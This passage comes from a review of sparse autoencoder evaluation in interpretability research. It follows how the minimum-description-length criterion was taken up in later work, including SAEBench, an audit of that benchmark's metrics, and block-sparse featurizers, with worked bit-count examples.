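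The paper's bound, L0 × (B + log₂ D), shows one way the ranking of two SAEs could depend on the error tolerance. Suppose one SAE has 25,000 features with 65 active, another has 400,000 with 55 active, and both have errors well below the tolerance before rounding. If a loose tolerance allows strengths of 4 bits, the narrow SAE needs 1,210 bits and the wide one 1,244. If a strict tolerance requires 10 bits, the narrow SAE needs 1,600 and the wide one 1,574. The ranking flips because the strict tolerance adds 6 bits for each active feature, and the wide SAE has fewer active features.

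L0 has a similar weakness, since the ranking of two SAEs can also change along the sparsity-fidelity frontier. Dunefsky thought such crossings might be useful, because a researcher could read one SAE for coarse information about an input and another for the details. Ayonrinde preferred to look for a single SAE with an internal hierarchy, and suspected that people want several resolutions partly because they have come to accept unwanted feature splitting as inevitable.

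## What later work took up and what it left out, from late 2024 to 2026

A single SAE can describe the same activation in more than one way. In October 2024, soon after the MDL-SAE paper came out, Ayonrinde argued in a forum post that this is another problem with judging SAEs by sparsity, and that using description length solves it.

### Two explanations of one activation

Take a dictionary with three features, where one direction is a combination of the other two:

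f₃ = f₂ − αf₁

The code (1, 1, 0) gives f₁ and f₂ a strength of 1 and leaves f₃ off, so it decodes to f₁ + f₂. The code (α + 1, 0, 1) uses f₁ and f₃ instead, and decodes to the same thing:

(α + 1)f₁ + (f₂ − αf₁) = f₁ + f₂

Both codes have the same error and two active features, so neither reconstruction nor L0 is a reason to prefer one. But a person who reads the labels will see f₁ and f₂ for one code, and f₁ and f₃ for the other. The SAE's own encoder outputs only one of the codes. Ayonrinde replies that a different encoder could output the other with the same dictionary, and that researchers have no principled reason to prefer the encoder they happen to have.

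Description length can break the tie because unusual strengths take more bits to report. If α is 3, the code with f₃ needs f₁ at a strength of 4. Suppose f₁ has a strength of about 1 on 2% of inputs and about 4 on 0.1%. A strength of 1 then takes 5.6 bits to report, and a strength of 4 takes 10. If f₂ and f₃ are equally common, (1, 1, 0) is shorter than the code with f₃ by 4.3 bits.

These frequencies are invented, and so are the distributions in Ayonrinde's own illustration. They show that description length can break a tie, but not that it always will. Two codes with equally common strengths would still tie. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the frequency of each strength depends on which codes the encoder chose for other inputs. An encoder that always preferred f₃ would make a strength of 4 common for f₁, so that strength would take fewer bits to encode.

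Ayonrinde's example from a real SAE is less convincing than the algebra. It uses three features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, that roughly fit the equation with α = 0.01. The automatic labels for f₁ and f₂ were only about symbols, while those for f₁ and f₃ together suggested someone expressing inability. But with α this small, f₂ and f₃ would point less than one degree apart if the equation held exactly. Either the dictionary has two near-duplicates with inconsistent labels, or the equation holds only loosely and the two codes decode to different activations. If they are near-duplicates, f₁ has a strength of 1 in one code and 1.01 in the other, which will often round to the same value. The shorter code is then the one that uses the more common of f₂ and f₃, regardless of which label is right.

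*Evaluating Explanations*, which Ayonrinde wrote with Louis Jaburi in 2025, lists finding unique explanations among the problems that description length has solved. The argument supports only the weaker claim that counting bits will break many of the ties that L0 leaves. The paper also criticises how researchers adjust SAEs. When an explanation falls short, they can widen the dictionary or allow more active features, and such changes look ad hoc without a clear justification.

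### The benchmark that explored a bit count

SAEBench, a large benchmark, could have shown whether description length picks out better SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, released a trial version in December 2024 and the paper in March 2025. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, on two small language models and evaluated them in eight ways.

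Karvonen and colleagues repeat the objection to an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. They write in their note on contributions that Ayonrinde, Karvonen and Can Rager "explored a minimum description length evaluation", but their eight metrics do not include one, and they give no reason for leaving it out. They cite Ayonrinde's later paper on a new type of SAE, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), but not the MDL-SAE paper.

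Their main finding is that a good position on the sparsity-fidelity frontier doesn't reliably predict good results on other measures. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires a small part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, then a larger part containing it, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the SAE to keep general features alongside specific ones. When L0 was below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven kinds on the frontier. Yet they did best on five of the eight metrics, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. One of these, RAVEL, tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

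Counting bits might not have picked the Matryoshka SAEs either. Under the bound L0 × (B + log₂ D), SAEs with the same width and precision have description lengths proportional to L0, so ranking them by bits at a fixed error gives the same order as the frontier. Adding up the entropy of each feature could change the order, because features fire at more uneven rates in some SAEs than in others. But as the example of parent and child features showed, this count can favour absorption. The benchmark is good evidence against relying on the frontier, but it doesn't show that description length would do better.

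The results on width are closer to the concern raised in the 2024 paper. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved, as did automated labelling scores. But absorption got worse for every kind of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most kinds also became worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is responsible. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so the widest ones may also have needed more training. If the pattern is real, extra width makes single features easier to label but less useful for isolating a concept, so someone who only wants readable features might still prefer a wider dictionary.

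Karvonen and colleagues also argue against reducing quality to one number. Lower L0 often helped people interpret features, higher L0 reduced absorption, and values between 50 and 150 were a reasonable compromise. Any combined score would need arbitrary weights. This also challenges MDL-SAEs, since its rule is to choose the SAE with the smallest total description length. A defender could answer that each task can have its own error tolerance, and so its own best SAE, but two tasks can tolerate the same error and still need different features.

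### Two metrics that failed an audit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the metrics now in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Chanin had worked on the original benchmark.

One of the two tests, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It removes the features most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), removes the features tied to one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

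When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. TPP was also very noisy. Over five runs on the same SAE with 50 features removed, its standard deviation was 23% of its mean. Chanin also found, on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, that SCR gave worse SAEs higher scores when it removed many features.

SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The evidence for these SAEs' advantage now comes from RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few features predict a labelled concept. Absorption is also the main remaining evidence that wider dictionaries separate concepts less well. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric, because it diagnoses one fault and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

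The other metrics often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven were plain measures of reconstruction. A bit count might do better, since it needs no labelled concepts and no language model as judge, and should vary little from run to run. But as Chanin points out, a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The audit did not include description length, so it doesn't show whether the SAEs with the shortest descriptions are the ones that recover the known features.

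### Counting bits for blocks of features

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, used description length much more fully. They cite the 2024 paper as a precedent for comparing dictionaries by description length. Pearce and Sharkey co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent adoption.

Their "block-sparse featurizers" replace single directions with blocks of b directions. An active block can add any combination of its directions, so it can represent a concept that varies, such as a curve that can have any orientation. An ordinary SAE tends to split such a concept into many features, each covering a narrow range of angles. A footnote in the MDL-SAE paper had already described group-sparse autoencoders, which work this way, as particularly interesting.

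Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction can't determine how large they should be. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to send an activation x to within a tolerance δ:

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The four parts are:

- **Which blocks are active.** C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks out of G.
- **The code.** z gives the position within each active block.
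- **The residual.** r is whatever the blocks failed to reconstruct, sent only as precisely as δ requires.
- **The dictionary.** Its bits are spread over the N tokens it serves.

Choosing 32 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions has 24,576 features, and choosing 96 of them takes about 902 bits. Using blocks saves about two thirds of the bits because each choice selects three directions.

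The formula restores the decoder's bits and also counts the bits needed to send the residual. Researchers can therefore compare dictionaries with different reconstruction errors, whereas the original method required training them all to the same error first. The formula estimates the bits for z and r from their variance. For example, a number whose variance is 16 times the tolerance takes ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, and one whose variance is below the tolerance takes almost none.

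Fel and colleagues base the tolerance on how much error downstream tasks can take. They took activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, rounded them more and more coarsely, and gave them to simple predictors for three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the rounded activations captured only about 80% of the original variance, while depth estimation needed about 90%. They therefore report their main results at an error of 20%. This is a sensible way to set the tolerance, but rounding tends to spread its error widely, while a dictionary may miss one concept completely. Performance on a task that depends on that concept could drop even when the total error is within the limit.

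Fel and colleagues trained 288 configurations across three designs, varying the width, the number of active blocks and the block size. In the Grassmannian design, which keeps the directions within a block at right angles, descriptions were shortest with two to four dimensions per block. In the design without this constraint, the best size was one to three. A one-dimensional block is a single direction, so in some settings larger blocks did not shorten the description. They warn that the minima are shallow and the grid of block sizes is coarse, and they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size.

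Their main comparison also keeps G and k fixed while the blocks grow, so it compares a dictionary of 8,192 single features, 32 of them active, with one of 24,576 directions, 96 of them active. Both need 298 bits to specify what is active, so the saving on labels doesn't explain the result. The larger blocks do better because the smaller residual saves more bits than the extra coordinates add. A stricter test would compare the best block dictionary with the best SAE of any width and sparsity.

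Other evidence for blocks doesn't depend on counting bits. On synthetic data made from known shapes, the three designs captured 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape on average, while a TopK SAE captured about 53%. On DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions effectively used only about three. But DINOv3 is a vision model, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would not suit language directly. They also report the best block size for each width but not the best width, which was the main thing the 2024 paper set out to find.

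### Borrowing the principle without the selection rule

Several papers on language-model SAEs cite the 2024 paper, including *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A paper can cite that work without counting bits or using them to choose an SAE, and some of the papers closest to the idea do neither.

Mencattini and colleagues, who measure the length of an SAE's message by L0, prove that requiring features to be closer to single concepts can never reduce the L0 needed for a given error. In their toy model, the requirement often increases it. The requirement only removes SAEs from the set of candidates, so the best remaining one can't beat the previous best. The same reasoning applies when length is measured in bits. Researchers who want one concept per feature may therefore have to accept a longer description than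 the minimum, so the MDL-SAE isn't always the SAE they want.

They also tested common interpretability metrics on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. A valid measure of how much features mix concepts should change in a predictable direction as L0 and error change, but none of the widely used metrics clearly did. Labelling features with a language model was the most expensive method and did worse than far simpler ones.

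Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, cite the MDL-SAE paper when discussing concepts that are split across several features. They propose a new training loss that encourages neighbouring image patches to share features. Shuffling the patches doesn't change the ordinary SAE loss, so that loss can't favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. The 2024 paper's bit count has the same limitation, because it adds up the entropy of each feature regardless of where in the image the feature was active.

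*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which Sharkey co-wrote, cites the 2024 paper and applies description length to a network's weights instead of its activations. The method tries to split the weights into simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. There is no SAE to select, and the components describe the network's computations, which a dictionary of activations leaves out.
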